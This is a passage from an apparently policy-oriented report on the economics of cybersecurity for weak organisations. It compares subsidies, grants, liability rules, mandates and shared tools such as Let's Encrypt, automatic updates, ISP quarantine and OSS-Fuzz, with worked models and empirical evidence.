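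Some operators finished the work only where a discount paid for it. Many that signed domain names in the Netherlands or Sweden also signed names in .com, .net and .org, apparently because they used one procedure for everything. But .com, .net and .org offered no discount for registering the signature with the domain above, and in about half of these cases the operators never did so, which left the signature unusable.

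A signature also protects only people whose network checks it, and the discount paid only for signing. In 2018 only one in five Dutch internet providers supported DNSSEC, and Dutch banks had almost completely ignored it, according to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018). SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* reports that when the telecoms company KPN later turned on checking for its customers, this covered 30 to 40% of Dutch internet users at once.

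Later evidence is more encouraging. A 2023 thesis, which the Swedish registry summarises in *Mapping the DNSSEC Quality of DNSSEC Secured .se Domains*, examined 100,000 signed Swedish names and found that 99.9% used recommended algorithms and 99.4% had valid signatures on their main records. Among keys of the most common older type, about 98% had the longer recommended length, and longer keys need replacing less often. The thesis didn't measure whether operators replaced their keys, and failure to do so was the main weakness in 2017.

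For two years, Norway's domain registry took 10% off the fee for domain names that stayed signed for a whole year. It also paid for training. The signed share held steady after the last bonus in December 2017, and was 58% in 2018. The temporary subsidy worked because most of the cost came at the start. The same approach is less likely to work for monitoring a network for intruders, which costs about as much in the fifth year as in the first.

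### Grants, vouchers and their running costs

Most public money for weaker organisations comes as grants. Congress created the largest American grant programme of this kind for local government, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States must direct at least 80% of the money to local services, so most of it goes to organisations that are likely to be weak. The programme lapsed in September 2025. Congress revived its legal authority that November but provided no money for new grants, according to StateTech (2025).

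The House passed a bill to extend the programme through 2033, but it stalled in the Senate. State and local associations have asked for $300 million for one more year (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, 2026). In November 2026, officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026).

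The timing was bad for organisations that had used grants to buy services with annual fees, because the federal government was also withdrawing part of its support for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had provided free monitoring and other help to 18,000 public bodies. If the local share of $300 million a year were divided equally among 18,000 organisations, each would get about $13,300. That might pay for a monitoring service, but not for someone to respond to its warnings.

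Pooling the money would help, but the rules have made this awkward. For a time the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers the grants, barred recipients from spending them on any of the centre's services. In July 2026, SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reported that recipients could buy individual services but not bundled memberships, because FEMA couldn't judge whether the price was reasonable. The rule has probably loosened since, because CIS, which operates the centre, says in its undated announcement *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that grants can now pay for membership too. FEMA's caution is understandable, but organisations without security staff often need a bundled service.

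The grants require recipients to contribute some of their own money. This discourages frivolous applications but also excludes towns that have nothing to contribute. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) mentions criticism of the requirement. The programme's effect is harder to judge. State officials, who want it renewed, have testified that it improved coordination and readiness, but their testimony can't be used to distinguish new protection from purchases they would have made anyway. FEMA has also stopped requiring recipients to complete a national security review, which could have provided comparable data.

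The Federal Communications Commission's pilot for schools and libraries, which began in 2024, offers up to $200 million over three years for firewalls, device protection, identity checks and monitoring. Applicants asked for $3.7 billion, more than 18 times the budget, and the commission selected about 700 of some 2,700. This demand suggests that many schools couldn't afford protection, though applying for a grant takes little effort and some applicants might have bought the protection anyway. The pilot doesn't pay the salaries of a school's own staff. A school can buy monitoring as a service, but it still has to find someone to rebuild an infected laptop, and it will probably need the subscription after the three years of funding end.

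Britain has tried paying for expertise. In 2015 the government announced £1 million of vouchers, worth up to £5,000 each, for small firms to buy specialist advice. At the full amount, that was enough for 200 firms in a country with about five million small businesses. A later programme gave selected small charities and legal-aid firms about 20 hours of expert help to meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed standard. Free labour is less likely to go unused than a free product, but this help was given only once, and the certificate expires after a year.

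Singapore's grants raise a different problem, because they may create new risk. Gaurav Keerthi, a former deputy head of the country's cyber security agency, argues in RSIS's *Why Singapore’s AI Push Needs a Cyber Layer* (2026) that the state is helping small firms use AI to build software they can't secure. One programme aims to increase AI use at 10,000 firms, and another offers S$150 million to give small firms access to AI tools. Keerthi would reserve at least 10% of such grants for security. He cites a 2025 attack on a printing company that exposed data on more than 11,000 customers of two banks, a case almost identical to that of the marketing firm.

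August and Tunca's results give some support to this worry. They sometimes recommend taxing the use of insecure free software, whereas Singapore subsidises the adoption of tools that often produce insecure code. Reserving part of the grant for security offsets some of the harm from that code.

The evidence for the proposed tenth is weaker. Keerthi derives it from a survey in which mature firms spent about 11% of their technology budgets on security, but those firms already have staff and spend the money every year. A tenth of S$150 million, divided among 10,000 firms, would be a one-off S$1,500 each. A firm that already buys some protection could also count that spending toward the tenth and use the freed money elsewhere.

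Keerthi insists that subsidies must go to protection that somebody actually operates. He would benefit from this rule, because he runs a company that sells such a service to small firms. But the low uptake of voluntary certification supports his view. By early 2026, fewer than one in 400 of Singapore's small and medium-sized firms had earned the country's Cyber Essentials mark, which shares a name with the British standard.

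### What should a subsidy for AI-enabled defence pay for?

If the slow step is installing patches, a subsidy for finding flaws sooner does little for the weakest organisation. In the earlier patching example, the small firm would still be exposed for 59 days. A grant that paid a technician to install patches in 10 days instead of 60 would cut the firm's exposure to nine days. In a weakest-link system, all five organisations would then be exposed for 50 fewer days.

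Such a subsidy would mostly pay for a list of the firm's machines and software, time to test and install updates, and replacements for equipment whose maker no longer updates it. AI can help decide which patches matter and check that nothing broke. But *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, acknowledges that the best results from AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings. It calls on Congress to fund both diagnosis and patching at small firms, utilities and open-source projects. For small firms, I would put patching well ahead of diagnosis, because most already have known flaws they haven't fixed.

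Open-source patches are a best-shot good, meaning that everyone's security depends on the best patch anyone writes. Money for maintainers should therefore go to whoever can write the best patches, even if that team is already strong.

Paying for results would avoid some of the waste in ordinary grants. A government could pay small suppliers for each quarter in which they install critical patches within, say, seven days. If a supplier needs 50 patches a year and each takes a consultant two hours at $100 an hour, the work costs $10,000. A subsidy of 64%, the same share as in the five-organisation example, would be $6,400 a year, or $64 million for 10,000 suppliers. That is about a fifth of what American states and cities have requested for one year of grants.

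Outside scans could check part of this cheaply, much as the registries checked for signatures. But scans reach only machines exposed to the internet, so a firm could patch those and neglect everything behind them. Occasional inspections would have to cover the rest, or the subsidy would repeat the mistake made with the signing keys.

The government would also have to decide who qualifies. Subsidising the firms with the worst patching records would fit the theory, but it would reward neglect and give other firms a reason to patch more slowly. Size and access to other organisations' data are harder to manipulate, and a subsidy based on them would still cover the marketing firm.

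## When do security mandates and liability work, and when do they fail?

A government can require protection instead of paying for it. It can set a minimum level and send inspectors, or it can let victims claim damages after an attack. Varian compares strict liability, where a party pays for the harm however careful it was, with a due-care standard, where it pays only if it took less care than required.

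### Why strict liability fails in the weakest-link case

Suppose the small firm in the five-organisation example has to compensate the four large firms in full whenever the system fails. The small firm then has a strong reason to be careful, but the large firms lose nothing from a failure, so they stop spending on protection. In a total-effort case this can be harmless, because the party with the lowest cost should do all the work anyway, and the rule can make that party liable. In the weakest-link case, the large firms' neglect reduces security from 0.50 to zero, whatever the small firm does.

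If the money went to the government instead, the victims would still have a reason to protect themselves. But if each of the five firms had to pay a fine equal to the other four's losses, the small firm would be willing to make 2.30 units of effort, and security could reach 0.90. That is more than is best for the group, because each firm would count everyone's benefit from a higher common level but only its own cost. The group's net benefit before fines would be 2.43, less than the optimum of 2.56. Firms that had done everything right would also pay fines after every failure.

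Varian's solution is to set the due-care standard at the socially optimal effort, x*. With two parties, if the second meets the standard and the first doesn't, the first can expect to end up with

v₁P(x₁) − (1 − P(x₁))v₂ − c₁x₁.

The middle term is the expected payment to the other party. (The paper prints a plus sign in front of it, but the next step of the proof works only with a minus.) One more unit of effort is therefore worth (v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁) − c₁ to the first party. At the optimum, (v₁ + v₂)P′(x*) equals c₁ + c₂. At lower effort P′ is larger, so the extra unit is worth more than c₂. The first party keeps adding effort until it reaches the standard, then stops because more effort would not make the system any safer.

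In the five-organisation example, the standard is 1.71 units. The small firm's expected payoff would be −0.04 if it complied, compared with −1.85 if it stayed at its old 0.69 units and had to cover the others' losses.

Varian notes that lower levels of effort can still be equilibria, and that the standard helps by giving everyone the same target. A shared target matters a good deal, since the students in the 1990 experiment did badly without one. In the five-organisation example, liability also gives the small firm a financial reason to meet the standard. If all five firms are at 0.3 units, the small firm can avoid an expected 2.96 in damages by spending another 0.71 to reach the standard, even though its effort alone makes nobody safer. The same reasoning rules out every other common level below 1.71 as an equilibrium, as long as courts collect the damages.

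### When does a mandate need funding?

The small firm does better by complying than by paying damages, but complying still leaves it with −0.04. It would do better to close down or leave the network, since either would leave it with zero. It may also comply only on paper and hope that nobody checks.

Liability does little to deter a firm with few assets. The small firm can cause losses of 4, but it can't pay more than it owns. If its assets are worth less than about 0.46, it does better to stay below the standard and risk bankruptcy. The marketing firm may well be in this position, since a leak of the bank's customer list could cost far more than a small agency's computers and office furniture would sell for.

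Without funding, the government could require up to 1.59 units before the small firm would rather leave. That would give security of 0.80, close to the optimum of 0.82. To reach the optimum, somebody has to give the firm at least 0.04, or 0.19 to keep it as well off as before. The large firms can easily afford this, because moving to the optimum is worth 0.22 to each of them.

A mandate also makes a subsidy cheaper. The previous section's subsidy on extra effort cost 0.33 because it had to make each additional unit worth buying. If a rule already requires the effort, the grant only has to keep the firm from leaving, and 0.19 is more than enough.

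The money to comply with a security mandate doesn't have to come from taxpayers. If every marketing firm that handles bank data faces the same rule, they can all raise their fees, so the banks that benefit from the protection pay for it. A firm that raised its fees alone might lose clients to a cheaper, less careful rival. A mandate most needs public money when the organisation can't raise its prices and nobody can easily replace it, as with a poor town's water utility.

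### What a standard leaves out

A regulator can more easily check whether a firm has a firewall than whether anyone reads the firewall's warnings. *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2016) models a firm with two kinds of protection, only one of which is subject to a standard, and finds that a stricter standard can leave the firm less secure.

When an attacker has to get past two kinds of protection, requiring more of one can leave security unchanged or even reduce it. Suppose a firm with the same costs as a large firm in the five-organisation example wants 2.30 units of effort in total, and puts 0.3 into its firewall and 2.0 into monitoring. If a new rule requires one unit of effort on the firewall, the firm can cut monitoring to 1.3, and security stays at 0.90. If proof of compliance also halves what the firm would owe after a breach,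 it wants only 1.61 units in total, and security falls to 0.80.

The danger is smaller when the attacker needs to defeat only one of the two defences, for example by using either an unpatched server or a stolen password. Patching the server then makes it more worthwhile to protect the passwords, since good patching is wasted if anyone can log in. A stricter standard does harm only if the standard is already high and compliance greatly reduces the firm's liability. Suppose costs are the same as before and perfect patching would cancel 80% of the liability. A rule that raises the chance of the server holding out from 0.90 to 0.99 then leads the firm to protect its passwords less, and the chance of them holding out falls from 0.60 to 0.51. The chance that both hold falls from 0.54 to 0.51.

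Suppose a regulator sets a standard for only one of two protections. The proofs in the *Electronic Companion to “Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security”* imply that if an attacker must defeat both, the regulator should set a lower standard than it would if the unregulated protection did not exist. If defeating either one is enough, the regulator should usually set a higher standard.

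Lee and colleagues also find that security is better when the firm bears more of the liability. This is in tension with Varian's rule, which frees a firm that meets the standard from all liability. Both results can hold, because Varian assumes that a court can observe all the effort that matters, in which case a full release does no harm. If a court can check the firm's firewall but not its monitoring, releasing the firm from only part of its liability would be safer.

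Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, look for a similar problem in more than 5,000 American hospitals between 2005 and 2013, a period with 938 recorded data breaches. Federal law required hospitals to protect patient data but left them much freedom in how to do it. The researchers distinguish substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, from symbolic adopters, which install it mainly to satisfy outsiders. They measure a hospital's investment by how many of ten security technologies it had.

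Across all the hospitals, having more security technologies was associated with more breaches. This association grew stronger over the years in the study's "symbolic" group but did not change significantly in its "substantive" group. Small hospitals, older ones and those in small hospital groups were more likely to be symbolic, which would be a problem for mandates aimed at weak organisations.

But Angst and colleagues did not observe how any hospital used its technology. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their breaches changed over time, and the researchers then interpreted one group as symbolic. Because of this sorting, the group with rising breaches would be expected to have more breaches. Recorded breaches may also have risen because better tools detect more break-ins, and because American rules began to require public reports of large health-data breaches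 in 2009. The results are consistent with paper compliance but do not show that it caused the breaches.

*Compliance Cautions* (2020) gives more direct evidence from an audit of three American standards, including those for federal tax information and card payments. It found that an organisation can comply fully and still have security problems. This is consistent with the breach at Target, which had a valid certificate when the attackers got in.

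### What happened under real mandates?

The chip-card liability shift is the closest real example of Varian's rule. From October 2015, card networks in the United States made whichever side had not adopted chips, the shop or the card-issuing bank, pay for most counterfeit-card fraud in shops. Payment records showed whether a shop had read the chip, so nobody had to inspect the shop. A shop that sold only sandwiches could decide that a new terminal wasn't worth the money and accept the risk.

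By 2019, Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three-quarters at shops that had made the change. The figure excludes shops that had not, and some criminals may have moved to those. Others moved to online purchases, as they had in Britain. Still, this is unusually good evidence for a security rule, because it counts fraud rather than compliance certificates. The rule covered one well-defined technology, and the party that neglected it paid for losses that were easy to trace.

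The card industry's general security standard is much harder to enforce. The banks that process card payments impose it by contract, and it covers everything from passwords to network design. Small shops can usually assess themselves with a questionnaire, so a shop that misunderstands a question may wrongly believe it complies.

The American defence department has had similar trouble with self-assessment. From the end of 2017, suppliers that held sensitive defence information had to meet 110 security requirements, but they mostly assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that suppliers were not consistently meeting them. The department then developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Its second phase, which requires outside assessments for many suppliers, was due to start a year later.

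Outside assessment makes it harder for firms to comply only on paper, but it adds a large fixed cost. The department estimated that an assessment against the 110 requirements would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years, and a larger one about $118,000. For a small firm with $1 million in annual revenue, that is roughly $35,000 a year, or 3.5% of revenue, not counting the security measures themselves. A specialised supplier with other customers may reasonably give up defence work.

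Britain's Cyber Essentials is far cheaper. The simplest certificate costs a very small firm a few hundred pounds a year. The scheme covers five basic controls, including prompt updates, and since 2014 suppliers have needed certification for some central government contracts, especially those that involve personal data. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful firms are more likely to get certified, so the certificate probably accounts for only part of that difference. Even a much smaller effect would be worth a few hundred pounds to a bank whose marketing firm holds its customer list.

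Electricity and water show how much funding matters. American power companies have had to follow security standards for well over a decade. The industry's standards body, NERC, enforces them under federal supervision and can impose fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 it fined one company $10 million for 127 violations. Many power companies can recover the cost of compliance through the prices that regulators let them charge. The strictest rules apply to the facilities that matter most to the wider grid, and local distribution networks are largely exempt. This suits a system in which central parties can do the most damage, but it leaves small networks less protected.

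In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to add security checks to their regular sanitary inspections of water utilities. Three states sued, joined by two water utility associations, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority. A court suspended the rule in July and the EPA withdrew it in October. One of the associations, the National Rural Water Association, now works with DEF CON Franklin on the voluntary Water Watch Center, which suggests that its members objected more to a federal rule without funding than to security itself.

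An older law already required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and plan for emergencies. In 2024 the EPA reported that over 70% of the utilities it had inspected since the previous September were breaking basic parts of that law, even though writing a plan is cheap compared with protecting a treatment plant.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers many sectors, including energy, health and transport. It generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and low turnover, but the larger firms it covers must manage the risks from their suppliers. Such rules would therefore probably reach the bank's marketing firm as clauses in a contract. If each of its 20 clients sends a different questionnaire every year, and each takes five hours to answer, the firm loses 100 hours a year that it could have spent installing updates. A single certificate that all the clients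 accept would save most of that time.

| Mandate | Who enforces it | Burden on small organisations | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-card liability shift | Card networks, by reallocating losses | A new terminal | Much less counterfeit fraud where shops adopted chips |
| Card security standard | Banks that process payments | Usually a self-assessment | Certified firms still suffer breaches |
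| US electricity standards | NERC and federal regulators | Lighter rules or exemption | Fines and audits, but attacks are too rare to measure the effect |
| EPA water rule | States, through inspections | Unfunded security work | None, because the EPA withdrew it |
| US defence certification | Contracting officers and outside assessors | About $105,000 over three years for an outside assessment | Too early to tell |
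| NIS2 | National authorities | Mostly indirect, through customers' contracts | Too early to tell; most countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing it into law |
| Cyber Essentials | Government buyers | A few hundred pounds a year | Fewer insurance claims, though careful firms are likelier to join |

Most of these mandates have clearly changed what organisations document. Only for the chip-card shift is there good evidence that they also reduced losses.

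### Supervisors respond to AI

*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) finds that financial supervisors responded to the new models in 2026 mainly by tightening existing requirements on patching and recovery, instead of writing separate rules for AI. There is a good case for this approach. The paper describes an attacker who used commercial AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take more than 150 gigabytes of data. Ordinary measures, such as patching, changing passwords and dividing networks into separate parts, could have addressed many of the weaknesses involved.

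The largest supervisory action of the year covered the roughly 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), the head of the ECB's supervisory board, asked each bank on 7 July for an action plan by 31 October. The plans had to name who was responsible, allocate resources and set deadlines. In the short term, the banks were to patch faster, improve monitoring and AI-enabled defence, and check that they were managing supplier risks properly. Replacing outdated systems was a longer-term measure. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the order also reached the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

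By 9 November the ECB was assessing the plans, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). It will compare them and tell the banks what it finds, which could eventually give them a common target. So far, though, the letter only requires banks to plan, and each bank proposes its own measures. The ECB also told banks to fix without delay the problems that earlier inspections had found. This may be the more useful instruction, because many banks had deficiencies in the review that Walker describes.

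Buch's letter says banks remain fully accountable for risks from technology services they outsource, and that contracts should allow for emergency patching. A bank can pass that duty on to a small supplier without funding the work. European supervisors have also started to question technology vendors directly about how they manage these risks, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*. When hundreds of banks share a supplier, this makes more sense than each bank sending its own questionnaire.

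The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies in June to fix the most dangerous flaws faster and let them postpone others. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four tests: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them control of the system. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

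A three-day deadline for fixing flaws is more feasible than it sounds. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed that quickly, while 60% could wait until the next regular upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Organisations of all kinds were already falling behind, having fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

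If the small firm in the earlier patching example had to follow the rule and did, its exposure would fall from 59 days to two. But the directive binds only federal agencies, and the previous one carried no penalty for missing a deadline (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). CISA encourages private organisations to follow the new directive too, but those most able to do so are probably the ones that already patch quickly.

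Some organisations can't meet such a deadline however much they spend. Patrick Miller, in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), argues that owners of industrial control systems have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move, and should instead take the systems off the public internet. Miller's company advises such owners, but his reasoning is sound, because whether outsiders can reach the machine is the only one of CISA's four tests that the owner controls. He cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems that anybody could reach online. A rule that accepts isolation as an alternative to patching would suit a water utility better than a three-day deadline.

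### When required testing slows defence

Some existing rules slow patching by requiring banks to test and approve changes before making them. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can exploit a flaw before a bank has finished testing the patch.

But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. One estimate cited by the ESRB puts the cost to the largest American companies at more than $5 billion. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost a bank 100, and five days of testing would remove that risk. Testing then saves the bank an expected 2. If each day without the patch adds an expected 0.2 in losses from attacks, the five-day delay costs 1, so testing is worthwhile. If faster attackers raise the daily loss to 0.8, the delay costs 4, and the bank does better to install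 the patch at once.

A fixed five-day test could therefore have been sensible in 2024 and harmful two years later. The ECB's letter allows for this by suggesting faster approval procedures for urgent fixes. CISA's directive similarly lets agencies postpone minor fixes, which frees staff to test the urgent ones.

Courts have dealt with changing technology before. In 1928, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing a weather forecast because neither had a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but in 1932 an American appeals court held the owner liable anyway, since a reliable radio was cheap and useful. A court might one day apply the same reasoning to a bank that never used AI to search its own code for flaws. Such a ruling would be harder to justify against the marketing firm, which writes no code. There, due care is more likely to mean automatic updates and a second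 proof of identity at login.

### Should the duty fall on users or on software makers?

Suppose 10,000 firms use a program, and each spends $200 of a technician's time to install a patch. One flaw then costs them $2 million in total, even if every firm installs the patch before an attacker arrives. If the maker could have found the flaw before release for $50,000, it should have done so, because that costs far less than forcing every user to patch. August and Tunca never found mandatory patching to be the best policy in their model.

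Lawyers call the party that can prevent harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. Varian warns that making this party bear all the liability is right only in special circumstances, such as the total-effort case. Preventing a flaw is close to a best-shot case, so strict liability for the software maker can work. But each user has to install the patch, and users would have little reason to do so if the maker had to compensate them for every later break-in. A sensible rule would hold the maker liable for harm before a patch is available, and reduce a user's claim if the user ignores the patch for months.

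The EU is shifting some of the responsibility for security to manufacturers. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold there, and allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. If enforced, they would prevent some of the problems caused by routers and office appliances that stop receiving patches, but only for new products.

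Since September 2026, the Act has also required makers to send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This may help others defend themselves, but it also makes it more likely that details of the flaw will leak before there is a patch. The authorities can delay passing on a report to reduce this risk. A leak would also do less harm than one during PHP's embargo, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw.

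A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability for defects, which can include a failure to supply security updates. But it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data, so a bank can't use it to recover the cost of a break-in at its marketing firm.

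Both laws exempt most volunteers who publish free software outside a business. Without that exemption, a programmer who maintained a popular library in the evenings might stop, and everyone who depended on it would lose the person best able to fix it. The company that builds the library into a product is responsible instead, which gives it a reason to help pay for repairs.

Software makers can't take over every security duty, because the customer decides who gets a login and what it can access. Even with perfect software, a bank would have to decide whether its marketing firm needs the whole customer list.

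## When is it better to supply shared tools than money or rules?

Subsidies and mandates leave each weak organisation to do the protective work itself, whereas a shared tool lets somebody do part of that work once for everyone. This turns part of a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one, because one good version of the tool is enough. The rest remains a weakest-link problem if each organisation still has to install the tool, adjust it and act on its warnings.

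### Who would pay for the tool?

In the five-organisation example, suppose a tool cuts the small firm's unit cost from 0.5 to 0.2. The small firm then puts in 1.61 units of effort instead of 0.69, and security rises from 0.50 to 0.80 for everyone. Each large firm gains 0.21 and the small firm gains 0.32, so the tool is worth building if it costs less than the combined gain of about 1.16.

No single large firm would pay more than 0.21 for the tool. The small firm would pay up to 0.32, but without security staff it could hardly build the tool itself. The four large firms could together pay up to 0.83 if somebody organised them and none held back in the hope that the others would pay. If the tool costs more than 0.83, the small firm or taxpayers would also have to contribute.

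As more groups use the tool, the gap widens between its total value and what a firm that belongs to only one group would pay for it. The tool would be worth about 1,160 in total across a thousand such groups, but no such firm would pay more than 0.32.

Aldasoro and colleagues make a similar argument about flaws in code that many financial institutions share. Whoever finds such a flaw gains less than the system as a whole does, so firms may search too little. The economists see this as a reason for coordinated scanning. The logic is sound, but discovery is no longer scarce in open-source software, where maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws to repair. There, the same argument now supports shared checking and patching more than further searches.

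A subsidy of 0.3 per unit would also cut the small firm's unit cost to 0.2, and would cost 0.48 per small firm. The cost of a tool hardly changes with the number of users, so a tool that costs 10 is cheaper than the subsidy once there are at least 21 small firms. A rule requiring the same 1.61 units without any help would leave the small firm with roughly nothing, whereas the tool leaves it with 0.48.

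Even a free tool can go unused. If setting it up takes staff time worth 0.4 and the small firm gains only 0.32 from it, the firm won't set it up, even though the group would still gain a net 0.76. The supplier can avoid this by switching the tool on by default or running it for the firm.

### Free certificates for websites

The clearest success among shared tools is Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site and set up an encrypted connection, so that nobody in between can read a customer's password. Before 2015, a site's owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to replace it. With Let's Encrypt, software obtains, installs and renews the certificate automatically.

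The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the encrypted share of web connections worldwide rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years and has stayed there since, based on measurements from the Firefox browser (ISRG, 2025). Its annual report puts the starting point at 39% (ISRG, 2025), so the rise was about 40 to 50 percentage points. The number of sites Let's Encrypt serves grew from 492 million to 762 million in 2025.

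Let's Encrypt did this on very little money. According to figures in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*, it served about 46 million sites in June 2017 with 11 staff and an annual budget of $2.61 million. By 2020 it served nearly 192 million with 13 staff and $3.35 million. The cost per site fell from about 6 cents to under 2 cents, and each additional site cost about half a cent.

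Many site owners never had to choose Let's Encrypt, because web-server programs, hosting platforms and content networks built it in (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019). On the first day it issued a million certificates, a good part of them were for Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites for many small businesses.

The automation also solved the problem of upkeep, which the subsidies for signed domain names did not. Dutch and Swedish operators collected a discount for signing names and then often kept the same key for more than a year. A standard Let's Encrypt certificate expires after 90 days, and the software replaces it without anyone having to remember. ISRG plans to cut the standard lifetime to 45 days by 2028, which will make replacing certificates by hand even less practical.

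Browser makers contributed to the rise alongside Let's Encrypt when they began to require encryption for more features and to show users more clearly when a site lacked it. This encryption protects data only in transit, so it doesn't stop a break-in at the site itself. Criminals can also get certificates for fake sites.

Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust paid to start the service. Donations still support it, so voluntary help can sometimes close the funding gap. But ISRG worries that people will take a service for granted if they never have to think about it, which would make donations harder to raise.

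### Updates that install themselves

Automatic updates also work because they require no action from the user. In 2009, Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich compared how quickly users of four browsers moved to new versions. Three weeks after a release, 97% of users of Google's Chrome, which updates silently, had the latest version. Firefox, which prompted its users to update, reached 85%. Safari reached 53%, and Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole program, reached 24%. The browsers differed in other ways, and Google had an interest in the result, but cPanel's automatic updates spread just as quickly in 2026.

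In the earlier patching example, an automatic update that reached the small firm within three days would protect it as much as CISA's three-day rule would. But the rule would work only if someone at the firm installed the patch and someone else checked.

### Are warnings enough?

Many shared tools detect a problem and leave the owner to fix it. Governments, for instance, scan the internet for vulnerable machines and warn the organisations that run them. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings about machines with flaws that ransomware gangs use. It reported that the owners then patched, shielded or disconnected 852 of them, or 49%. Some owners would have done so anyway, and CISA had no unwarned group for comparison.

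*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a Dutch internet provider, which a conference talk by Noroozian identifies as KPN. It studied customers whose cameras, routers or other devices were infected with Mirai, a program that takes over poorly protected devices and uses them to attack others. Customers were randomly assigned to three groups. The provider quarantined one group, whose members could reach only 41 approved websites and a page explaining how to clean the device. It sent the second group only an email. For comparison, it told the third group nothing for 14 days.

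| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The email had no detectable effect. Quarantine reduced the share of customers still infected from 26% to 8%, but the study included so few customers that the true effect could be much larger or smaller. Many customers recovered without a warning, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai.

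The quarantined customers still had to act, and many did the wrong thing, such as running antivirus software on a computer when the infected device was a camera. But quarantine gave them a reason to try. An infected camera mostly harms strangers, so its owner loses little until the provider cuts off the internet connection, which makes the owner bear part of the externality.

The provider has little incentive to quarantine customers, because it pays for the resulting help-desk calls while strangers get most of the benefit. Çetin and colleagues therefore expect quarantine to be hard to expand. It is still feasible on a fairly large scale. In an earlier study, Çetin, Altena and colleagues found that the provider had already quarantined 1,208 customers a total of 1,736 times in seven months of 2017. But it never quarantined its business customers or warned them about such infections. Only 58%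 of their devices were clean after 14 days, and the median infection lasted 198 hours. A marketing firm with a business connection would have been in that group.

A protective domain-name service needs less from the recipient, which only has to change a setting once. The service blocks lookups of addresses known to belong to criminals, so an employee who clicks on a link to one doesn't reach the site. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has provided such a service to public bodies since 2017, and the US National Security Agency offers one to defence contractors. These services block many millions of lookups, but nobody knows how many would have led to a break-in.

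Taking down a criminal's website protects everyone and requires nothing from the potential victims, so it is almost a pure best-shot case. The British centre reported that its takedown service reduced the typical life of a fake government website from 42 hours to 10.

### Who uses open-source defence tools?

Some shared tools leave more work to the recipient. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, tests open-source programs by feeding them altered inputs until something breaks. It covers more than 1,000 projects, and by May 2025 Google credited it with helping to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities. Google provides the computers, but each project has to supply build instructions and a small test program, and its maintainers have to fix what the service finds. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* mentions a flaw that OSS-Fuzz had found but that was still unfixed when teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge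 found it again.

DARPA released the systems from that contest in August 2025, hoping for "broad adoption" (DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025)). More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, judged all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system needed more than 20 rented machines and a cloud environment that had since shut down. Chin and colleagues had some reason to stress the problem, because they were presenting their own remedy. Four of the seven teams had also released a version of their system, or a guide, for running it on a single machine. Even so, publishing the code was clearly not enough to get the systems widely adopted.

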